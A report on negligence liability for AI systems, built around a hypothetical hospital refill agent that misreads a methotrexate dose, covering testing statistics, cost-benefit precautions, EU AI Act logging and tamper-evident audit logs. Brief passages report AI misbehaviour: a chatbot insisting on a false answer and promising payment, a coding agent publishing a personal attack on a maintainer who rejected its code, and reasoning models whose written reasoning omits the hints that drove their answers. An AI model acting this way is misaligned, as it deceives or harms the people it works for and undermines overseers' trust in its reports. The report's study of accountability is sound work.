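A developer needs some idea of P before it can use the formula, and it gets one by testing. Suppose it runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

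With 30,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the error rate is one in 10,000, or 100 errors a month at the hospital's volume of a million decisions. A company could therefore advertise 30,000 refill decisions without a dangerous error and still have a product as dangerous as the refill agent, whose developer found 10 errors in 100,000. Lowering the bound to one error a month would take three million clean tests. If a pharmacist charges $6 to check each one, the cost rises from $180,000 to $18 million. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer that fixes the fault, drops the case and keeps reporting a clean run overstates its evidence.

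The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of the hospital's requests involve records imported from other clinics, and the agent misreads one in 100 of those and makes no mistakes elsewhere. It then makes 100 dangerous errors a month. A developer that tested only the hospital's own records could run 30 million cases without seeing an error. Even a random sample of 30,000 would contain only about 300 imported records, and if the agent got all of them right, the bound for imported records would be 3/300, or one error in 100. A careful developer would test more heavily the kinds of request where it expects errors, then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of real requests.

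Short tests can miss failures that appear later in a session. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, calculated how a much simplified language model would draft a legal brief from a prompt that mixed ordinary facts with an unsettled question of law. The model repeated facts twice, produced six correct pieces of legal analysis and then invented a case. A lawyer who checked only the opening would have trusted the rest. The researchers modelled a single attention head, one of the many components a language model uses to weigh earlier text, and chose the numbers that represented each kind of content. Their result is a reason to test long sessions as well as short ones, but it does not show how often full-sized systems fail this way.

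### Pricing each precaution

Suppose one in 10 of the refill agent's dangerous errors injures someone, at an average cost of $50,000. With 100 dangerous errors a month, the expected harm is 10 × $50,000 = $500,000 a month. The hospital could have a pharmacist check some decisions before they take effect, again at $6 each. The developer can use the test results to identify the riskiest decisions, such as those involving imported records or drugs whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one.

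| Precaution | Monthly cost | Harm prevented each month | Due under the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the riskiest 2% of decisions (20,000) | $120,000 | $400,000, if it catches 80% of the dangerous errors | Yes |
| Check the other 98% as well (980,000) | $5,880,000 | At most $100,000 | No |

If the developer had priced both rows together, it would have compared a $6 million cost with a $500,000 reduction in expected harm and concluded that no checking was due. That would have ruled out the cheap and valuable checks in the first row, each of which prevents about $20 of expected harm, compared with about 10 cents for each check in the second.

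The 80% figure is too high if pharmacists get bored and approve whatever they see. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, warns that people who oversee AI have unavoidable cognitive limits and may take the blame for faults in the system. The first check would still be worth its cost if it caught only a quarter of the errors, because a quarter of $500,000 is $125,000.

Whether the duty requires a precaution also depends on which precautions are already in place. If the developer first adds an automatic dose limit, which costs $10,000 a month and stops 80% of dangerous errors of every kind, $100,000 of expected harm remains. Pharmacists who catch 80% of the remaining errors would then prevent $80,000 of harm at a cost of $120,000, so the duty no longer requires their check. A claim that the hospital should have used pharmacists is therefore weaker if the dose limit was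 in place.

Testing is itself a precaution that costs money. Having pharmacists check the developer's sample of 100,000 decisions cost $600,000, but without it nobody would have known the problem existed or where to put the first check. Since that check prevents $280,000 more harm each month than it costs, the sample pays for itself in a little over two months.

B should also include any harm that the precaution causes. If checks delay refills, a patient with epilepsy may run out of medicine and have a seizure. A hospital that counted only its pharmacists' wages would therefore underestimate B.

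### Objections to pricing injuries

Hand acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that his formula applies a quantitative test to things that have no common measure. A judge can look up a pharmacist's hourly wage but not the price of chronic pain. Courts often value injuries by their effect on earnings, which makes the harm from carelessness towards retired or poorly paid people look smaller.

The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. The developer and the hospital save $5.88 million a month by leaving 98% of decisions unchecked, while two patients a month are injured as a result. Those patients did not agree to the risk, and if a court finds the savings reasonable, they get no compensation unless strict liability applies. Gregory Keating has argued that where death or serious injury is at stake, people should take every feasible precaution, even when its costs exceed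 its benefits. On that view, the hospital would have to make the remaining checks if it could afford them and still run a useful service. It probably could not, because checking every decision would bring back most of the work the agent was supposed to remove.

Juries may also dislike a company that did the calculation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Ford could have corrected the design cheaply, so it would probably have failed Hand's test as well. But the economist W. Kip Viscusi found in a 2000 experiment that mock jurors did not reward companies for weighing costs against lives, even when the companies had put a high value on a life. A developer's lawyers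 therefore have a reason to discourage engineers from writing down their calculations, and the product would be harder to improve without those records.

The objections are strong where a small change in the value placed on an injury would change what the duty requires. In the refill example, it would not. The duty requires the first check if the average injury costs more than $15,000, and requires checking the other 98% only if it costs more than $2.94 million. People who disagree widely about the value of an injury can therefore agree on what the hospital should do. They would disagree if the remaining errors were often fatal. For example, if three in 10 of those injuries were deaths, and each death counted as $10 million, the duty would require checking the other 98% too.

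### How developers can bound what goes wrong

Human review is expensive, so developers usually look for cheaper safeguards first. The AI Act requires some of these from providers of high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A developer can begin by defining the conditions of use, and might approve the refill agent only for adults, listed drugs and records created in the hospital's own system. These limits make test results more meaningful because the developer knows what to sample. But Article 9 also requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to try to remove or control risks through design, with instructions to users as a supplement. If hospital staff will predictably give the agent imported records, a ban in the manual is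 weak protection, but the software could refuse the records.

Input checks written in ordinary code can automatically look for a missing weight, an unfamiliar unit or an abbreviation with several meanings before a request reaches the learned system. In the methotrexate case, such a check would have stopped the request at the "M" and prompted a pharmacist to confirm whether it meant Monday or morning. Article 15 calls for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from their surroundings, and a strange record from another clinic is a typical example.

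Output ranges are limits set by the developer that no order may exceed, whatever the model produces. For methotrexate, the developer could follow an established recommendation. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, has for years urged hospitals to make a weekly schedule the default for the drug in their ordering software and to block daily orders until someone confirms that the patient has a cancer for which daily doses are appropriate. A developer that copied this rule would have prevented the poisoning without knowing anything about busy servers or rounding. The rule would not catch every error, since an agent can order a normal dose of the wrong drug.

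A system can also abstain, handing over a decision when it is too uncertain. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when machines that read printed characters should abstain, and his answer closely resembles Hand's formula applied to one decision at a time. A dangerous refill error causes $5,000 of harm on average, because one in 10 leads to a $50,000 injury. If a $6 review reliably catches the error, the agent should abstain whenever the chance of a dangerous error exceeds 6/5,000, or 0.12%. That chance averages at least 0.4% among the riskiest 2% of decisions and about 0.002% among the others.

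Abstention works only if the system's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. It might have worked in the methotrexate case, since the model gave two tokens nearly equal scores and software could have detected this. But an agent that had learned to read "M" as "morning" would have made the same mistake with high confidence. The developer therefore has to test the confidence scores, for example by checking whether decisions with a predicted error rate of one in 1,000 go wrong about that often.

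In a staged release, the developer starts with a small share of cases and expands as evidence comes in. The refill agent might handle 1% of requests at first, chosen at random, with a pharmacist checking all 10,000 each month. Three months without a dangerous error would give the same upper bound on the error rate as 30,000 error-free laboratory tests, one in 10,000, but from real cases at this hospital. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the pharmacists would expect to catch about three dangerous errors in those months, before any patient took the medicine. A staged release cannot replace earlier testing, because Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market.

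An error rate measured on one version of the agent may not apply after the company retrains it or another firm changes the underlying model it supplies. Retesting can cost less than the first round, because the developer can run the new version on the same 100,000 requests and have pharmacists review only the decisions that differ from the old ones. If the two versions disagree on 500, the review costs $3,000. The developer also needs fresh cases from time to time, because engineers who keep using the same set will gradually tune the system to it.

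Article 15 supports this practice by requiring systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. A provider could use this rule to set limits on later learning in advance.

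Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 states how often a system may fail. Article 9 requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it must choose its target before seeing the results. Article 15 requires it to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider that promised at most one dangerous error in 10,000 could not quietly change the target to one in 5,000 when the system fell short.

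The Act's standard of care also differs from Hand's. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which could cover a design change that costs more than the harm it prevents. But Article 8 lets providers take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 requires them to judge the remaining risk "acceptable", which leaves room to consider cost. The pharmacist check on the other 98% of decisions is feasible, but it controls the system's use rather than changing its design. Article 9 requires such controls only "where appropriate", so a provider could reasonably argue for leaving the check out.

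The safeguards a developer used or decided against can later become evidence of how careful it was. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's "safety architecture" as a proxy for the standard of care and trace each design decision to the people who made it. In the refill case, a court would look at the missing dose limit and ask who decided to leave it out. This approach avoids treating the agent itself as careless and gives the claimant more definite evidence than the model's internal workings would.

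### Industry custom and professional standards

A developer accused of testing too little often replies that its competitors test no more. The leading American case on this defense is another shipping case, the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Hand. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale, and each lost a barge. Radio forecasts had predicted strong winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were the masters' own and did not work.

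The tug owner argued that the trade had not generally adopted radio receivers. Hand answered that common practice is usually reasonable but does not limit what the law can require, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind new devices. A receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and very useful to a tug towing half a mile of barges. Hand also found that the trade had no custom on receivers, because one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left radios to their crews, though lawyers often cite the case as one in which a court overrode an industry's custom.

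Industry custom still helps determine what the duty requires. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand suggested that custom might decide whether a barge needed an attendant at night, a question on which he could not easily weigh the costs and benefits himself. A developer can likewise rely on industry practice when choosing among testing methods of uncertain value. But industry practice would be a poor defence for omitting the methotrexate limit, which is cheap and which experts have recommended to hospitals for years.

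Published standards are a more formal kind of evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, agrees that compliance with a good standard would be persuasive evidence of care, though not automatic proof. But he points out that NIST leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risk. A jury could use the framework to criticise a developer that had no process for assessing risk, but not to decide whether one dangerous refill in 10,000 was too many.

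Choi also applies the ordinary standard to individuals. Everyone who builds models, from an unpaid hobbyist to a paid expert, would have to know the techniques that a reasonable modeller would know. Ignorance of a common method would be no excuse, but nobody would have to adopt research that practitioners had not yet taken up. Under this standard, the refill agent's engineers would have to know about random sampling and dose limits, but probably not about an experimental way to read a model's internal states.

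In much of the United States, courts instead judge doctors and lawyers by whether they followed the customs of their profession, and jurors may not decide that the custom itself was unreasonable. A doctor may even follow a minority school of thought. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that this rule suits work that society cannot do without, where bad outcomes are unavoidable and practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain. Without the rule, a jury might blame a surgeon for every patient who dies.

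Choi doubts that building AI systems fully qualifies. Bad outcomes are unavoidable, but modellers mostly use similar methods and can often measure their errors, which makes it easier for them to agree on common standards. He also thought in 2024 that AI was not yet an essential service, so in the article he favours strict liability in the short term. He expects courts to move later to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree, and to professional custom where they do not. In the essay on negligence, published the same year, he supports custom more as the immediate standard, because practices are changing quickly, and he says fault should be the starting point.

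A judge has the least reason to defer to custom on the parts of the work that can be measured. If pharmacists can count the errors in a random sample of refills, the judge does not need to trust the profession's instincts about how many go wrong. Custom is more helpful for questions such as how to clean old medical records or which model design to use, since competent engineers may disagree about these with no test to settle the matter in advance.

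### Comparing the system with people

A court could ask whether the system hurts people too often instead of examining each precaution. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that a system be considered negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate of everyone who does the same work, human and AI. He argues that comparing it with people alone would become too lenient as AI improves, and that comparing it with AI alone is often impossible because too few similar systems exist.

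The refill agent injures 10 patients per million decisions. Suppose that elsewhere people make nine million refill decisions and injure 180 patients. With the agent's own million decisions included, the combined rate is 190 injuries in 10 million, or 19 per million, and the agent passes easily. Some years later, AI systems make nine million decisions and injure 45 patients, while people make one million and injure 20. The combined rate is now 6.5 per million, so the agent would fail even if it still injured only 10 patients per million.

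The proposal would give a company a reason to release a system that makes the activity safer and to withhold one that makes it more dangerous. It would also not require anyone to explain a particular output, which helps when even the developer cannot. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted the harshest consequence, that a company owes nothing when its self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone, as long as its cars cause fewer accidents than the current baseline.

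That consequence is hard to reconcile with *Carroll Towing*. An agent could beat the average and still lack a $120,000 check that would prevent $400,000 of harm every month. Under Hand's formula, its developer or the hospital would be in breach, while under Diamantis's rule neither would owe the injured patients anything. A good average may also hide poor results for one group. In the earlier example, patients whose records came from other clinics would suffer nearly all the errors. The comparison with pharmacists is better used as one piece of evidence. A developer whose system does much worse than pharmacists has a lot to explain, but one whose system does better should still have to explain why it left out a cheap safeguard.

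### The Hangzhou ruling on false chatbot output

A Chinese court has applied a fault standard to an AI system's false output. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, its reply maintained that the answer was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he entered the university's information, the chatbot's reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company there for 9,999 yuan.

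The court dismissed the claim, almost certainly in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives that month and cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had taken effect. The lawyer Ivy Liang places the decision in January 2026, when the Chinese press covered it widely.

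The court first held that the promise of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, and the company had not adopted this one. The court then decided that the user had to prove fault under Article 1165(1) of China's Civil Code. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, the court rejected strict product liability for four reasons: a general chatbot is a service without a specific use or workable quality standards, its text is not usually highly dangerous, its provider cannot adequately foresee or control what it writes, and strict liability might hold back the industry.

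The precautions required of the provider depended on the kind of output. It had to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits. For ordinary inaccuracies, it had to warn users prominently that the chatbot could be wrong, with more direct warnings where important interests were at stake. It also had to use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the same newspaper that a provider must prevent prohibited content, so a single illegal output is enough to show fault, but it need only make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy.

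The company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care. The claim would have failed anyway, because the user offered no evidence that he had lost money or missed a chance to apply, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about applying.

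According to CTILS, the court expected a provider's measures to bring reliability up to the market average. Hand would not have accepted a standard this close to custom, because the average can be too low when a whole industry neglects a cheap safeguard. The court was also generous to providers about what they can foresee, since a company can measure how often its chatbot invents facts about universities and decide whether the chatbot should look up every campus before naming it.

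How much a provider's precautions matter also depends on the kind of legal claim. DLA Piper (2026) reports a German case in which a company's chatbot made false statements. The court applied the rules on misleading commercial practices and held the company's two managing directors responsible regardless of what data had gone into the chatbot. It prohibited the statements and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A court can order a company to stop misleading people without deciding whether the company took reasonable care. The Hangzhou case differed because the user sought damages.

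The Hangzhou decision does little to help the refill agent's developer, because the court said that providers in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. A notice that the agent may be wrong would not help the methotrexate patient, who never saw it.

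## Audit logs: what must be recorded, kept and read

The methotrexate patient took a weekly drug every day because the refill agent misread one letter in her record. Nobody could discover this without knowing what the agent read and what it ordered. An audit log provides that information because it is an automatic, timestamped record of what the system received, what it did and what it was allowed to do.

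Hospital staff use the log to notice failures, for example by counting the daily methotrexate orders that the agent sent last week, so it needs fields that software can search. Engineers use it to reconstruct a single decision after a patient falls ill, which requires the full text that the agent read. Lawyers and regulators use it to prove what happened when people may doubt the hospital's word, so it must be protected against later changes. A hospital that keeps only monthly totals might notice a problem but could not explain or prove what happened in any particular case.

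### One refill decision in the log

Suppose the agent handled the patient's request on 12 September 2028. A useful entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 September 2028, 09:14:07 UTC | What else was happening at that moment |
| System version | Refill agent 4.2, with the exact model version and settings | Whether the developer had tested this version |
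| Input | Request for more methotrexate, patient 48213 | What the agent had to decide |
| Retrieved record | "Methotrexate 10 mg M", imported from another clinic | What the agent read |
| Tool call | Create order: methotrexate 10 mg, every morning, 28 days | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission used | May order up to 28 days' supply without approval | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
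| Output | Order accepted; label reads "Take 10 mg every morning" | What took effect |
| Human approval | None required, none given | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |

The log should contain the retrieved text, not just a link to it. If a nurse later corrected the record to "Monday", an investigator who followed the link would find a clear instruction and look for the wrong fault. The approval field should contain "none required" when no approval was needed, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the order or that the software failed to record the approval.

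A version number helps only if the developer knows how it made that version. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends giving every dataset and training run its own identifier, so that engineers can trace a bad decision back to the data used to train the model. If they found that "M" usually meant "morning" in the training data, they would have reason to expect the same mistake with other drugs.

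### What the AI Act requires

The 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's logging rules but did not change their wording. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for at the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose;
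- the provider's monitoring of the system after release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but does not say which data to record. A developer of the refill agent might therefore argue that it was enough to record every order without the text behind it. That argument would be weak for a system that decides on medicines, because nobody could trace the methotrexate order back to the "M".

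Article 12 covers what the system can record. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the refill agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the record of the model's inputs while the hospital holds the record of what the dispensing system received. Each must keep its own record, but neither article requires them to make sure the two records can be linked.

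The hospital could not simply switch off logging to save money. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep other records much longer than the logs, for ten years after the system goes on the market. These are the technical documentation (which smaller companies may now supply in a simplified form), the quality management system documentation, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by the outside bodies that assessed the system. A regulator could therefore still study how the developer designed the refill agent in 2035, even if both companies had deleted every record of what it did to this patient. While the logs exist, Article 21 lets the authorities demand access to those under the provider's control.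 It gives patients no such right, so they depend on other laws and court orders.

The logging requirement starts on the same postponed dates as the Act's other high-risk duties, and even some systems sold after those dates will be exempt. According to the preamble to the amending regulation (text published by the Council of the EU, 2026), the exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model. A provider that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can therefore keep selling others as long as the design stays the same. A private hospital that buys the refill agent in 2029 could receive a product to which Article 12 has never applied, and would be wise to require logging in the purchase contract.

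### Draft standards for logging

Technical standards should eventually specify more precisely what to record. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation. The European one, EN 18229-1, builds on it and adds the link to the AI Act that creates the presumption.

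Neither the international standard on AI system logging nor the European one was final in mid-2026. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By June it had reached the final draft stage, while the European standard had just gone out for comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced in October that it had published the reference of a standard for high-risk systems, but that standard covers quality management.

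*EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes the international draft as of December 2025. Systems would make log entries during routine operation, during automatic checks and when a person intervenes. The entries would include times, the components involved and, where privacy permits, the users. The draft is most detailed about errors, for which entries would include the error code, its severity, the operation that failed, any retries, the fallback, whom the system notified and how the system recovered.

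This detail would help when a database stops responding, but not in the case of the methotrexate patient. The agent read her record, sent a valid order and received a confirmation, so no component reported an error. The developer therefore has to record ordinary decisions as fully as failures, because a dangerous decision can look ordinary until somebody falls ill.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment suits a learned system because its developer will discover new kinds of error after release. Once the developer knows about the ambiguous "M", it can have the software flag every abbreviation with more than one meaning and count how often the agent encounters one.

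### Making changes visible with a hash chain

The hospital and the developer control the logs that may later be used against them, so other people need a way to detect alterations. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that whoever controls an agent's logging should keep tamper-evident records of its prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. A hash chain is a common way to make records tamper-evident.

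A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the fingerprint has 256 binary digits. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known practical way to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

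hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function.

Suppose the methotrexate order is entry 500,000, and an employee changes "every morning" to "every Monday" after the patient complains. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the employee calculates a new fingerprint, entry 500,001 no longer matches its own, which depended on the old one. The employee would have to recalculate every later fingerprint in the log.

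Someone with full control of the system could do that in seconds. The hospital can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour. The fingerprint is a single number that reveals nothing useful about patients, but any later change to the entries it covers will produce a mismatch. An employee could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

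The chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the software writes "approved by pharmacist" whenever an approval screen times out, it will produce an intact chain of false approvals. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. To find missing events, the hospital has to compare the log with another system's records. If the agent's log for September contains 870,000 orders and the dispensing system received 870,012, twelve orders are missing from the log. Refused requests never reach the dispensing system, so the hospital would check those against the list of requests that patients submitted.

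### Following an agent across tools and companies

An agent's decision can pass through several systems, each with its own log. Suppose the developer of the refill agent has it give the dosing schedule to a sub-agent (a second AI system working under its instructions), and the sub-agent asks another company's service to check for drug interactions. The logs can be joined if the entry for each step includes an identifier for the whole request and notes which earlier step triggered it.

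| Step | Who keeps the record | Action | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital | Receives the request | Patient |
| B | Developer | Main agent reads the imported record | A |
| C | Developer | Sub-agent turns "10 mg M" into a daily schedule | B |
| D | Drug-safety company | Checks the drug for interactions and finds none | C |
| E | Hospital | Dispensing system accepts the order | B |

An investigator can start at E, follow the last column back to B, and then look at everything else B started. This leads to C, where "M" became "morning". The drug-safety company can also show that it answered only the question it received.

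Matching the logs by time would be much less reliable. A million decisions a month is about 23 a minute, so if two companies' clocks differ by five seconds, about two other requests will fall within the gap, and more at busy times.

Mukherjee and Chang show how sub-agents can hide the connection between a person's instruction and the harm. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several sub-agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for copying, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. A log that linked each sub-agent to the instruction that created it would show whether the copying began with the user's words, the developer's design or something an agent read, though it would not settle who was at fault.

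When an agent deals with an unfamiliar party, a shared request number is not enough, because that party also needs to know whose agent it is. Alan Chan and colleagues discussed agent identifiers and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), and considered ways of tying an agent's actions to a legally recognised person or company in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). With such an identifier, an outside pharmacy could see which hospital was responsible for an order from the refill agent. The log also needs the permission field, because the identifier would not show whether the hospital had permitted that order.

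Real incidents leave less orderly evidence. Yao discusses a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator reportedly gave it broad freedom and did not read the post before it went out. Yao expects the evidence in such a case to be spread across configuration files, scheduled tasks, comments on the coding site, blog drafts, the operator's prompts, records of which model was running and the platforms' own logs. No single company holds all this evidence, and some may disappear before anyone asks for it.

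A hospital can test whether its own logs would do better by drawing 200 past decisions at random and giving an investigator only the logs. For each decision, the investigator would try to establish who made the request, what the agent read, which version was running and who approved the result. Staff would then check the answers against other records. If all 200 reconstructions succeeded, the rule used earlier for error-free tests would give an upper bound of 3/200, so the hospital could be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of its decisions could not be reconstructed from the logs.

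### What a log does not explain

Yao argues that courts can classify an agent's harmful step by asking four questions that a log can answer:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, that the agent took without confirmation?

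In the methotrexate case, the log would show that the answer to all four questions is yes. The hospital had told the agent to handle refills, the order followed from that goal, the agent had permission to send it, and nobody confirmed an order that could kill. These answers quickly identify the missing confirmation, a human decision that a court can judge, but they do not explain why the agent read "M" as "morning".

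Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include that text. It is useful evidence but may not describe what produced the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and examining cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%. Both models are old now, but an investigator should still treat an agent's stated reason as a lead to check. Yao's second question has the same weakness, because a stated subgoal can make a harmful step look better connected to the user's goal than it was.

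Running the request again may not reproduce the error, because few logs would record enough to recreate how the busy server rounded numbers on 12 September.

An investigator can still learn a lot from repeated runs. If the log contains the complete input, an engineer can run it 1,000 times. Suppose the agent reads "M" as "morning" in 300 runs and as "Monday" in 700. The engineer still cannot say why the agent chose "morning" on that particular day, but now knows that the error could have happened any time the agent read the record. The engineer can then replace "M" with "Monday" and run the request another 1,000 times. If the error disappears, the abbreviation was very probably a cause, which the developer can fix.

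These experiments require the same version of the model. Article 18's ten-year rule covers documents about the system but does not mention the model, so a developer could retire that version and still comply. The developer of a system that handles medicines would be sensible to keep each released version for as long as patients can sue over its decisions.

### Six months against the time allowed for a lawsuit

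The six-month minimum is much shorter than the time an injured person usually has to sue.

| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| Logs under Articles 19 and 26(6) | At least six months |
| Medical malpractice claim in New York | Usually two and a half years |
| Other negligence claims for injury in New York | Usually three years |
| Negligence claim for injury in England | Usually three years from the injury, or from when the claimant knew enough about it |
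| Claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive | Three years from when the claimant knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear |

If the hospital kept log entries for exactly six months, it would delete the methotrexate entry on 12 March 2029. In New York, the patient could normally bring a malpractice claim for another two years. Many legal systems give injured children extra time to sue. American law requires parties to stop routine deletion once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but if the hospital first heard of the injury in the eighth month, the entry would already be gone.

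Six months is the minimum, but the period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, and injuries from medicines can take time to appear and longer to trace. Other laws may also require longer retention. German law, for example, requires doctors to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends, and a log entry that documents a treatment decision may belong in those records.

Storage costs are a weak reason to delete logs early. If each entry is 200 kilobytes, a million decisions a month produce 200 gigabytes a month, or 24,000 gigabytes over ten years. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the full archive would cost $480 a month, less than paying a pharmacist to check 100 decisions. Under Hand's formula, the privacy risk of holding so many medical details for so long is a heavier burden than the storage cost.

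### Privacy limits on logging

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. A log of refill decisions contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data.

The GDPR makes exceptions to the right of erasure for legal obligations and for establishing, bringing or defending legal claims, so a patient cannot usually insist that a hospital erase a log entry it is legally required to keep. But a hospital that kept all patient data indefinitely in case a patient sued would have trouble showing that it needed to.

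One compromise is to shorten old entries. After a year, for example, the hospital might delete the text the agent read but keep the drug, dose, schedule, software version and approval. Staff could still count daily methotrexate orders from three years ago, but an investigator might no longer see the "M" that caused one of them. The hospital could reduce this loss by keeping full entries longer for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose, and by replacing patients' names with codes and storing the key elsewhere.

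Deletion also breaks a hash chain, because a missing or shortened entry no longer matches its fingerprint. The usual solution is to store the patient's details separately and put only their fingerprint in the chain. The hospital can then delete the details without breaking the chain. A fingerprint of a short text can still reveal the text. Anyone who suspects the text was "methotrexate 10 mg M" can calculate that phrase's fingerprint and compare the two. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and the hospital can destroy the number when it deletes the text.

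Limiting what the agent can read helps even more. If an agent refilling an arthritis prescription opens the patient's psychiatric notes, the log must either copy those notes or leave out part of what the agent saw. The hospital can avoid this choice by blocking the agent's access to the notes.

### When nobody reads the log

Reading one month's log of a million entries, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,800 hours, or the full working time of some 17 employees. The hospital therefore needs software to count and compare entries, and people to review the results and a random sample of decisions.

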